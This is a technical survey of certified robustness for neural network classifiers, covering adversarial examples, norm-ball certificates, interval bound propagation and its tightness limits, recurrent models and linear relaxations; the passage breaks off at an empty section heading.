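# Certified robustness of neural networks: guarantees for single inputs and their limits

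## What a certificate claims about one input

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input, within a stated small limit, alters a neural network's prediction on that input. For a photograph, the limit might be that no pixel gets brighter or darker by more than about 3 per cent of the full range. Researchers want such proofs because networks that do well on ordinary test pictures often fail on copies that a person can't tell from the originals, and testing has been a poor way to find which networks have this weakness. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, but the definitions also apply to other networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a yearly contest for verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs. Its test problems include networks that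 issue turn advisories to aircraft and networks that screen medical queries.

### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for a picture, the list of its pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and computes one score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

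$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x)$$

The prediction is correct while the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, is positive. If a photograph of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat", 5.8 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.3, and a change to the picture causes an error only if it reduces the margin by at least 1.3.

A very small change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would give a picture a chosen wrong label while leaving it a valid image. With an ordinary optimisation routine, they made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They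 named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 made one small network err on 5% of images, while adversarial changes a fifth that size made it err on all of them.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Take a two-class model whose margin is $w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This reduction grows with the number of pixels, even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every weight is plus or minus 0.01 and $\epsilon$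 is 8/255, the worst change lowers the margin by 0.96. Changing each value by $\epsilon$ in its own random direction typically shifts the margin by about 0.017, some 55 times less, so random testing will almost never come near the worst change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, which takes a single backward pass to compute. A step of 0.007 per value, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed the label that the GoogLeNet network gave a photograph. At a step of 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

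### Two ways to measure a small change

A guarantee covers an exactly defined set of changed inputs, called the perturbation set. This set is usually a norm ball, which contains every input within distance $\epsilon$ of the original, as measured by a chosen norm.

In the $\ell_\infty$ ball, each value may change by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others. For a CIFAR-10 picture with $\epsilon = 8/255$, each of the 3,072 values may move up to eight brightness steps in either direction. Counting only whole steps, each value has up to 17 options, which allows up to about $10^{3780}$ pictures, too many to check one at a time.

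The $\ell_2$ ball limits the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared movements. With a radius of 0.5, an attacker can move one value from mid-grey to black and leave the rest alone, or move all 3,072 values by about 0.009, a little over two steps each. Neither this ball nor the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 contains the other. Moving one value from mid-grey to black exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit, while moving every value by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, far outside the $\ell_2$ ball. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known.

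### Why testing by attack was not enough

One way to test a network's robustness is to attack it and measure its accuracy on the attacked inputs. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in many small steps that raise the loss, and moves it back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside. Designers of defences ran attacks like this and reported the remaining accuracy. But an attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which.

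Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined how often attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. They took nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that had been presented without proofs as able to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which spoil the slope information that attacks follow but don't remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

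One defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack, over more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another defence recoded each pixel as a string of zeros and ones, an operation with no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards as usual but replaced the recoding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30% from the claimed 80%, which the designers had reached by also training on adversarial examples. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training (training on attacked pictures), and their accuracy under attack was modest, at 47% for the better one. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that "a defender must show no attack can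 succeed", since an attacker needs only one success. They left out two further defences because those came with provable claims.

Testing then improved, but new defences were still broken. By 2020 nearly all of them came with results against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences and circumvented them all, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had tried. No single attack would have worked on every defence. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), made comparisons fairer by running four attacks with fixed settings and counting the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. It is still a search for adversarial examples, so a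 fifth attack might succeed where those four fail.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. It also tests whether language-model agents can break defences. The best single agent broke 21% of real defence implementations, and an ensemble of agents in the paper's published version broke 37%. Those were 2025 models, so a defence that holds only because nobody has yet found an attack is probably less reliable now.

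The most direct evidence that surviving an attack does not prove robustness comes from networks built to show it. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to misclassify one secretly chosen point inside the ball around a picture and to resist attack everywhere else. They discarded every case in which a stronger attack found a counterexample, which left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. A tester who relied only on those attacks would wrongly judge the network robust in all 206 cases.

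### The certificate as a formal statement

A point-wise certificate replaces the search with a statement about every member of the ball at once. In the form that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give it, for a network with weights $\theta$, an input $x_0$ with label $y$ and a radius $\epsilon$:

$$\forall x' \in B(x_0, \epsilon): \quad \arg\max_j f_\theta(x')_j = y$$

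A certificate guarantees that the network predicts class $y$ for every $x'$ in the ball around $x_0$. The prediction is $y$ whenever the margin is positive, so the guarantee holds if the smallest margin in the ball, $m^*$, is positive. Proving this doesn't require computing $m^*$ exactly, because a provable lower bound $L$ on $m^*$ is enough if $L$ is positive. An attack gives an upper bound instead, since every $x'$ it tries has a margin of at least $m^*$. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) accordingly treats attacks as overestimates of robustness and certificates as underestimates.

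For the two-class weighted sum above, $m^*$ is exactly the margin on the clean picture minus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, a picture with a clean margin of 1.0 still has a margin of 0.04 after the worst possible change, so it gets a certificate, while a picture with a clean margin of 0.9 does not. Deep networks have no such formula, and finding $m^*$ exactly is NP-hard, so researchers put most of their ingenuity into finding a good $L$ with little computation.

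In this statement, the weights, the input and the ball are fixed, and only $x'$ varies. The guarantee holds throughout the ball, even if the attacker knows the weights, the defence and the proof, has unlimited computing power, and uses a method that nobody has invented yet. It does not extend beyond the ball. A second photograph of the same cat is a different $x_0$, and a slight rotation can change so many pixel values that the result leaves the ball. The certificate also doesn't apply if $\theta$ changes, whether through further training or through tampering with the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) treats such tampering as a separate problem because it requires reasoning about the whole training run.

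Another assumption, which no proof can check, is that $y$ is the right answer throughout the ball. This is hardly in doubt when the radius is a few brightness steps, but at large radii someone has to argue for it. Goodfellow and colleagues did so for their digits by noting that people could still read them.

### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true property. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that always returns "not proved" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete. Certificates depend on soundness. A sound but incomplete method fails to certify some robust inputs, but it never gives a false guarantee.

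Incompleteness also explains why the certified radius, the largest radius at which a method proves that the prediction stays constant, can be smaller than the true radius. For the weighted sum with a margin of 1.0, the two radii are equal, at about 8.3/255. For a deep network, a looser method gives a smaller certified radius on the same picture, even though the network is equally robust.

A verifier can have bugs even when the method behind it is sound. Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their planted counterexamples and found bugs in three of them, including α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner of the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools in that competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner had one such case against 3,164 solved problems, while an early prototype had 955. A subtler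 problem is rounding. Many proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers work with finite precision, so when a margin is extremely close to zero the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network. In practice, "proved" therefore means proved by a particular program, though these problems matter little for an image with a comfortable lower bound.

### Four outcomes, and certified accuracy

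Running both an attack and a verifier on a single picture has four possible outcomes. If the verifier proves that the prediction is constant over the ball and the prediction is right, the picture is certified and correct. The verifier can also prove that a wrong prediction is constant, so that a truck the network labels "ship" stays a "ship" for every $x'$ in the ball. (Here the margin uses the predicted class in place of the correct one.) If the attack finds a change within the ball that alters the prediction, the prediction is not constant over the ball. If both fail, so that $L$ is not positive and no counterexample has been found, the picture is undecided.

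Robustness alone is a poor score because a network can be certifiably robust on an input it misclassifies. A network that labeled every image "ship" would be certifiably robust on every image at every radius, but it would be right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method certifies at a stated radius.

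One of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe shows how the count works. Its author trained a network on CIFAR-10 to be easy to certify at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The network classified 83.54% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.04%. Another 658 pictures timed out. A misclassified picture is its own counterexample and needs no search, so the time-outs should all fall among the 8,354 correct ones. Of these, 6,604 have certificates and 658 are undecided, which leaves 1,092 that some change within the ball defeats. The share of test pictures on which the network is both correct and robust thus lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A faster verifier could raise the certified figure within that range without anyone touching the network, so the number belongs to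 the network, the method and the time limit together. (What it implies about pictures outside the test set is a further question.)

### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

The certificates described so far are deterministic, meaning that a sound method is never wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish these from probabilistic certificates, where the method may certify a non-robust input with probability at most some small $\alpha$. This probability comes from the method's random draws. A probabilistic certificate still makes a claim about every $x'$ in the ball, but that claim may be false.

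Randomised smoothing certifies a noise-averaged version of a network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimated how often the network predicts each class on noisy copies of an input. The method abstains when the result is too close. They used 100,000 copies per input and an $\alpha$ of 0.001, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023). Since $\alpha$ bounds the probability of a false certificate for each input, one should expect at most ten false certificates across 10,000 inputs. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting score "approximate" certified accuracy to distinguish it from a deterministic one.

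Some work uses "probabilistic" for a weaker kind of claim. *PROVEN* (2018) assumes that the change to the input is random, with a known distribution, and bounds the probability that the prediction stays the same. Its certificates improve on worst-case ones by up to about 75% at a confidence of 99.99%, because they don't have to hold for every $x'$. Such a guarantee may suit a noisy sensor, but it offers little against an attacker, since the worst change in the weighted-sum example was about 55 times as damaging as a typical random one.

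## Interval bound propagation

A certificate requires a provable lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses interval arithmetic to find one with little computation. Each input value becomes an interval, and every operation in the network acts on intervals instead of single numbers. This gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound that hold for every input in the ball. IBP suits the $\ell_\infty$ ball best because that ball is already a box, with one independent interval per pixel. For an $\ell_2$ ball, one has to start from a box that encloses it or from several boxes that cover it.

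The method is older than its use on neural networks. Ramon Moore published a book on interval analysis in 1966. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general theory of proving properties of programs by running them on sets of values that a computer can store and update easily, such as boxes. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) credits Gehr and colleagues (2018) with applying the theory to neural networks. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev were the first to train a certifiably robust network on interval bounds, also in 2018, according to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Later that year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues made the approach work on much larger networks in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.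 Current certified training still builds on it, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

### From one layer to the next

Most classifiers alternate between affine layers and activation functions. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, $Wx + b$ (convolutions are a special case). An activation function acts on each sum separately. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

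For an affine layer, it is convenient to describe the box by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, which is half the width of each interval. The new centre and radius are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. An input that can move by $r_j$ and has weight $w_j$ moves the sum by at most $|w_j| r_j$. In the worst case all these contributions push in the same direction, so the radii add up.

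An increasing activation function takes its smallest value at the lower end of an interval and its largest at the upper end, so IBP applies the function to both ends, $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$. For example, a ReLU maps the interval $[-0.4, 1.2]$ to $[0, 1.2]$. The method is sound because each box contains every output that the layer can produce from the previous box. The final box therefore contains every set of scores that the network can produce from the ball.

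The certificate concerns the margin between the correct class and a rival, so the last layer should bound this margin directly. Subtracting the rival's highest possible score from the correct class's lowest possible score can give a looser bound, because both scores depend on the same neurons. Suppose the correct class is "cat", and a neuron that can move by 0.1 in either direction has weight 3 in the "cat" score and weight 2 in the "dog" score. Bounding the scores separately takes 0.3 off "cat" and adds 0.2 to "dog", which lowers the margin by 0.5. But the neuron enters the margin with weight $3 - 2 = 1$, so it can lower the margin by only 0.1.

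Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last layer with the margin. If $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the final weights and constant for class $i$, and $\mu$ and $r$ describe the last hidden layer, the bound against class $i$ is

$$L_i = (w_y - w_i)\cdot\mu + (b_y - b_i) - |w_y - w_i|\cdot r.$$

The lower bound $L$ is the smallest $L_i$ over all rival classes, and the picture is certified if $L$ is positive. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the merging brought a small but consistent gain, mostly in small networks.

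Each affine layer takes two matrix multiplications, one for the centres and one for the radii, so computing the bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. Working directly with the lower and upper ends would take four multiplications per layer. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, one pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, and two minutes with a method based on linear relaxations, which are tighter.

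### A network with two neurons

The price of this speed is already visible in a network with two inputs and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5.$$

At the input $(1, 0)$ both neurons output 1 and the margin $m$ is 1.5. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around this input, $x_1$ lies between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$, and $x_2$ lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The sums $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both have centre 1 and radius $2\epsilon$. For $\epsilon$ up to 0.5 neither interval reaches below zero, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Adding the two lower ends and subtracting 0.5 gives

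$$L = 2(1 - 2\epsilon) - 0.5 = 1.5 - 4\epsilon.$$

This is positive for every $\epsilon$ below 0.375, so IBP certifies the prediction up to a radius of 0.375.

The true minimum is higher. Where both neurons are active, $x_2$ cancels out and $h_1 + h_2 = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$. Where one or both are inactive, the sum is at least $2x_1$. The smallest margin is therefore $2(1 - \epsilon) - 0.5 = 1.5 - 2\epsilon$, reached at the input $(1 - \epsilon, 0)$. The true radius is 0.75, twice the certified radius.

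The missing half comes from treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, each neuron has the interval $[0.2, 1.8]$, and the interval bound of $-0.1$ is the margin when both are 0.2. But $h_1$ is 0.2 only at the input $(0.6, -0.4)$, where $h_2$ is 1.0 and the margin is 0.7. Lowering $h_2$ to 0.2 would require $x_2$ to be $+0.4$ instead of $-0.4$. IBP stores a range for each neuron but not how the neurons depend on the same inputs. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives an even simpler example, in which $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in $[-1, 1]$, although it is always zero.

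The same loss can be seen geometrically. The first layer turns the square ball into a diamond whose corners lie at distance $2\epsilon$ from the point $(1, 1)$. The smallest axis-aligned box around the diamond has twice its area, and the margin is lowest at the box's corner $(1 - 2\epsilon, 1 - 2\epsilon)$, which no input in the ball can reach. Numerical analysts call this enlargement the wrapping effect.

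How much precision IBP loses depends on both the function and how the network computes it. Within radius 0.5, the two-neuron network computes $2x_1 - 0.5$. A network with the single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ computes the same function there, and IBP gives exactly $1.5 - 2\epsilon$ for it. Baader and colleagues give another example, in which two networks compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the output of one network by $[0, 1.5]$ and that of the other by the exact range, $[0, 1]$.

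### Why the loss compounds with depth

In a deep network, every layer starts from a box that is already too large and enlarges it again. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, calculated this for networks without activation functions, in which everything reduces to matrix products. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a vector of ones. The smallest box around the true outputs and the box that IBP finds have the same centre, but their radii are

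$$|W_L \cdots W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon\mathbf{1}.$$

Contributions with opposite signs cancel in the smallest box but not in IBP, which takes absolute values at each layer before multiplying. For the two-neuron network with both neurons active, the product of the two layers is $(2, 0)$, so the smallest box has a radius of $2\epsilon$. IBP takes absolute values first, which gives $(2, 2)$ and a radius of $4\epsilon$. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius the tightness, which is 0.5 here and 1 when IBP is exact.

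With random weights, the tightness is far lower, because a sum of $d$ terms with random signs typically grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the sum of their absolute values grows like $d$. For two layers with 500 neurons between them, Mao and colleagues obtained a tightness of about 0.056, which means the IBP intervals are about 18 times too wide. Their bound for deeper networks includes one such factor for every two layers, so with six layers at least 500 neurons wide, the intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide.

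Shi and colleagues found that, under a standard way of choosing starting weights, a layer whose neurons each have $n$ inputs multiplies the average interval width by $\sqrt{n}/4$. This factor was 45 for the largest layer in their experiments. Smaller starting weights would keep the intervals narrow, but they would shrink the true range of outputs just as much, so the bounds would be no tighter relative to that range.

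Ordinary training does little to repair this because its loss doesn't depend on the interval bounds, and adversarial training does little either. Mao and colleagues measured the tightness of a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, using very small balls so that the calculation for linear networks carries over. After adversarial training at radius 2/255, the tightness was 0.001. If the worst change in the ball actually lowers the margin by 0.01, IBP then deducts about 10, and hardly any image has a margin that large. An undecided result from IBP on a network like this is therefore almost no evidence that the network is fragile.

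Training on the interval bounds raised the tightness to 0.80 at radius 2/255 and 0.98 at 8/255. For networks trained this way, IBP comes close to methods that need much more computation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues could not rule out errors on 68.44% of test images with IBP alone, compared with 67.96% using an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image. At 2/255 the gap was wider, at 55.88% compared with 49.98%.

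High tightness restricts the weights severely. In a network of two linear layers, IBP is exact only if each input affects each output in the same direction through every hidden neuron that connects them. The two-neuron network doesn't meet this condition because $x_2$ raises the margin through $h_1$ and lowers it through $h_2$. If IBP is exact and no weight is zero, a network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs has $d^2$ signs for the inputs' overall effects on the outputs, but only $2d - 1$ of them are free, or 19 out of 100 when $d$ is 10. Such a restriction should reduce accuracy, and it did in Mao and colleagues' experiments.

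### What interval-certifiable networks can represent

Since the loss depends on the weights, one can ask whether a good function always has some network that IBP handles well. Baader and colleagues proved that it does. Their theorem takes a continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance $\delta > 0$. It guarantees a ReLU network $n$ such that, for every box $B$ in the region,

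$$[l + \delta,\; u - \delta] \subseteq n^\sharp(B) \subseteq [l - \delta,\; u + \delta],$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on $B$, and $n^\sharp(B)$ is the interval that IBP computes for the network. The classical approximation theorem for neural networks concerns only the values at single points. Here a single network also has interval bounds that are right to within $\delta$ on all boxes at once, large or small.

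The proof cuts the range of $f$ into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each slice. Each small network has its output clipped, so IBP can never be wrong about a slice by more than the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute any error. As an example, Baader and colleagues take $f(x) = 3x - x^3$ between $-2$ and $2$, with five slices and a tolerance of 1.6. On the box $[-1, 1]$ IBP gives $[-2, 1.2]$, while the true range of $f$ is $[-2, 2]$. (The interval is sound for the network, which only approximates $f$.)

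The theorem doesn't limit the size of the network or provide a way to find it by training. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to produce an accurate network that IBP can certify, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most activation functions in use. The known construction grows exponentially with the size of the domain, and the paper shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient construction exists in general, even when starting from a robust network.

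Mirman and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict the theorem of Baader and colleagues (the same three people). Take the points $-2$, $0$ and $2$ on a line, labelled minus, plus and minus. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so balls around them don't overlap if the radius is below 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that there is no single ReLU network for which interval analysis can prove the right sign on all three balls at every radius below 1.

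Robust networks for this task exist. The function $1 - |x|$ has the right sign throughout all three balls, and a network can compute it as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On the ball around 0, IBP treats both ReLUs as if they could equal $\epsilon$ at once, although one of them is always zero. Its lower bound is therefore $1 - 2\epsilon$, so it certifies only up to radius 0.5. A different network might do better, but IBP can't certify any network at every radius below 1. A network that is right on all the balls must output exactly 0 at both $-1$ and $1$, where the balls meet. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points on a line, IBP includes that output for some smaller interval strictly between the points. Here that interval lies inside a ball of radius below 1 around the middle point, so IBP can't exclude an output of 0 on that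 ball.

The two theorems are compatible because their requirements differ. If the target is $1 - |x|$ and certificates are required at every radius up to 0.99, the true margin is at least 0.01 everywhere, so Baader and colleagues' theorem with $\delta = 0.005$ guarantees a suitable network. No fixed $\delta$ is small enough if certificates are required at every radius below 1, because the margin then approaches zero.

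Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result explains the gap between certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 60% at the time, and ordinary accuracy, above 95%. This probably claims too much, because benchmarks use a fixed radius and the three-point argument matters only if the balls around differently labelled images come close to touching. The hardness result of Wang and colleagues seems to explain the gap better, since it is consistent with good networks existing but being hard to find.

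A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues doesn't need the balls to touch, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The points lie on a line, 2 apart, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ at each point. For any radius $\alpha$ up to 1, IBP cannot certify any one-hidden-layer ReLU network on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more such points. At a radius of 0.1, the limit is reached at 25 points. A one-hidden-layer network can classify any number of these points robustly, so requiring interval proofs does restrict networks this shallow.

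Both the approximation theorem and the three-point theorem assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, and there are only finitely many of these. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that for any target function, rounded to floating-point numbers, some network has interval bounds that are exact on every box between $-1$ and $1$. With real numbers, the bounds would have to be exact on uncountably many boxes rather than finitely many, and Hwang and colleagues cite proofs that this is impossible even for some simple functions. Mirman and colleagues' argument also no longer works, because there is a largest floating-point number below 1, so the radius can't keep getting closer to the boundary. This theorem, too, only shows that such networks exist, and doesn't make them any easier to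 train.

### Boxes in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and update a stored state at each step, so a long text has the same effect as many layers. Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied when interval bounds remain useful over an unlimited number of steps in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*. They write the update as $h_t = T_t h_{t-1} + u_t$, where $h_t$ is the state, $T_t$ determines how much of the old state carries over and $u_t$ is the new contribution. The behavior of the boxes depends mainly on $T_t$.

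In Mamba and some related models, each number in the state is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, separately from the others. The numbers don't mix or change sign, so there are no cancellations for IBP to miss. Xie and Alanwar proved that boxes then stay exact over time, given the intervals for $T_t$ and $u_t$ at each step, but computing those intervals is still lossy. In their ordinarily trained models, IBP overstated the loss of margin by a factor of about 500 to 178,000. Lengthening the context from 256 to 4,096 tokens multiplied the median factor by only 0.69 to 1.06.

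Other models rotate their state, and there the wrapping effect returns at every step. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two state values, in which each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. If each input can vary by $\epsilon$, the true state never gets further than about $4.7\epsilon$ from zero. The upright box around a rotated box is larger, however, and its radius grows by a factor of 1.2 per step in spite of the shrinking:

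$$r_t = 2.5\,\epsilon\,(1.2^t - 1).$$

After 50 steps the radius is about $22{,}700\epsilon$. A disk keeps its shape when it rotates, and using disks instead of boxes keeps the bound finite. In two trained models of this kind, the box bounds grew too large for the computer's number format on almost every document when 1,024 tokens of context came before it. With disks, Xie and Alanwar certified 89% of documents for one model and 93.5% for the other in the limit of an infinitely long context, but only for changes of $10^{-8}$ to the numbers that represent each word.

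In LSTMs and GRUs, two older designs with gates that control what the state retains, IBP's intervals can widen from step to step even when the network itself shrinks differences between states. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM with two hidden units whose reachable states all lie within a distance proportional to $\epsilon$ of one another. Yet for every positive $\epsilon$, the box that IBP computes eventually approaches a width of at least 0.94, and a smaller $\epsilon$ only delays this. In their trained models, the typical certified radius for a changed word 16 steps from the end of the text was about a ten-thousandth or less of the radius for a word next to the end. IBP certified nothing for words 128 or more steps away.

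All these models were small, with two layers of width 64. Under a more realistic attack, which replaces words with synonyms, IBP certified no documents for the ordinarily trained models. Attacks did not change about half of the predictions, so the models' true robust accuracy could be anywhere between zero and about 50%.

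## Tighter deterministic bounds: linear relaxations, exact search and Lipschitz networks

Interval bounds are loose because they don't capture how several neurons depend on the same input. Linear relaxations preserve much of this information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its inputs instead of constants. Verifiers can also combine these bounds with a search over the neurons' on/off states, which settles every case if it runs long enough. Lipschitz networks need no search because their designers choose layers for which a known constant limits how much any change to the input can affect the output.

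### The triangle relaxation

Let $t$ be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and $z$ the output, and suppose $t$ stays between $l$ and $u$ for every input in the ball. If $l \geq 0$ the ReLU passes $t$ on unchanged, and if $u \leq 0$ it always outputs zero. Such neurons are stable, and a verifier can treat them exactly. A neuron with $l < 0 < u$ is unstable, and its graph has a kink at zero. The smallest convex set that contains this piece of the graph is a triangle:

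$$z \geq 0, \qquad z \geq t, \qquad z \leq \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l}.$$

The last inequality bounds $z$ above by the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. Every pair $(t, z)$ that the neuron can produce lies in the triangle, so a bound that holds on the whole triangle also holds for the neuron. Replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle turns minimising the margin into a linear program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. The program's minimum is a sound lower bound $L$ on the margin.

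The triangle is enough to repair the two-neuron network of the previous section, where $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $m = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so $h_1 \geq x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \geq x_1 - x_2$. Adding the two inequalities makes $x_2$ cancel:

$$m \;\geq\; 2x_1 - 0.5 \;\geq\; 2(1 - \epsilon) - 0.5 \;=\; 1.5 - 2\epsilon.$$

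This is the true minimum. The relaxation therefore certifies the full radius of 0.75, while interval arithmetic stops at 0.375.

### Bounding backwards from the margin

Linear programs become slow to solve when a network has many thousands of neurons. CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) replace the solver with substitution. They keep only one lower line and one upper line for each unstable neuron. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line gives the bound $z \geq \alpha t$, which is sound for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

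The calculation starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the same replacement works one layer down. Repeating it down to the pixels gives a lower bound on the margin of the form $a \cdot x + c$, where $x$ is the picture. The minimum of this expression on the $\ell_\infty$ ball is its value at the original picture minus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $a$, as in the weighted-sum model at the start. The calculation takes absolute values only at this last step, after terms with opposite signs have cancelled, whereas interval bound propagation takes them at every layer.

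At $\epsilon = 0.6$, both sums in the two-neuron network range from $-0.2$ to $2.2$. If both lower lines have slope $\alpha$, the bound is $2\alpha x_1 - 0.5$. Since $x_1$ is at least 0.4, this gives $L = 0.8\alpha - 0.5$. With $\alpha = 1$ the bound is 0.3, which is exact, but any slope below 0.625 fails to certify the picture. A common rule minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines by setting $\alpha$ to 1 if $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and to 0 otherwise, so it picks the right slope here. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Every intermediate choice of slopes is sound, so the program can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

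The method needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. CROWN finds these bounds by running the same backward calculation from each hidden layer in turn, with one linear function for each neuron in the layer. This takes far more computation than interval arithmetic. The extra computation is manageable when checking a trained network but is a serious obstacle during training, where tighter bounds can also, surprisingly, produce worse networks.

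### Where the triangle fails

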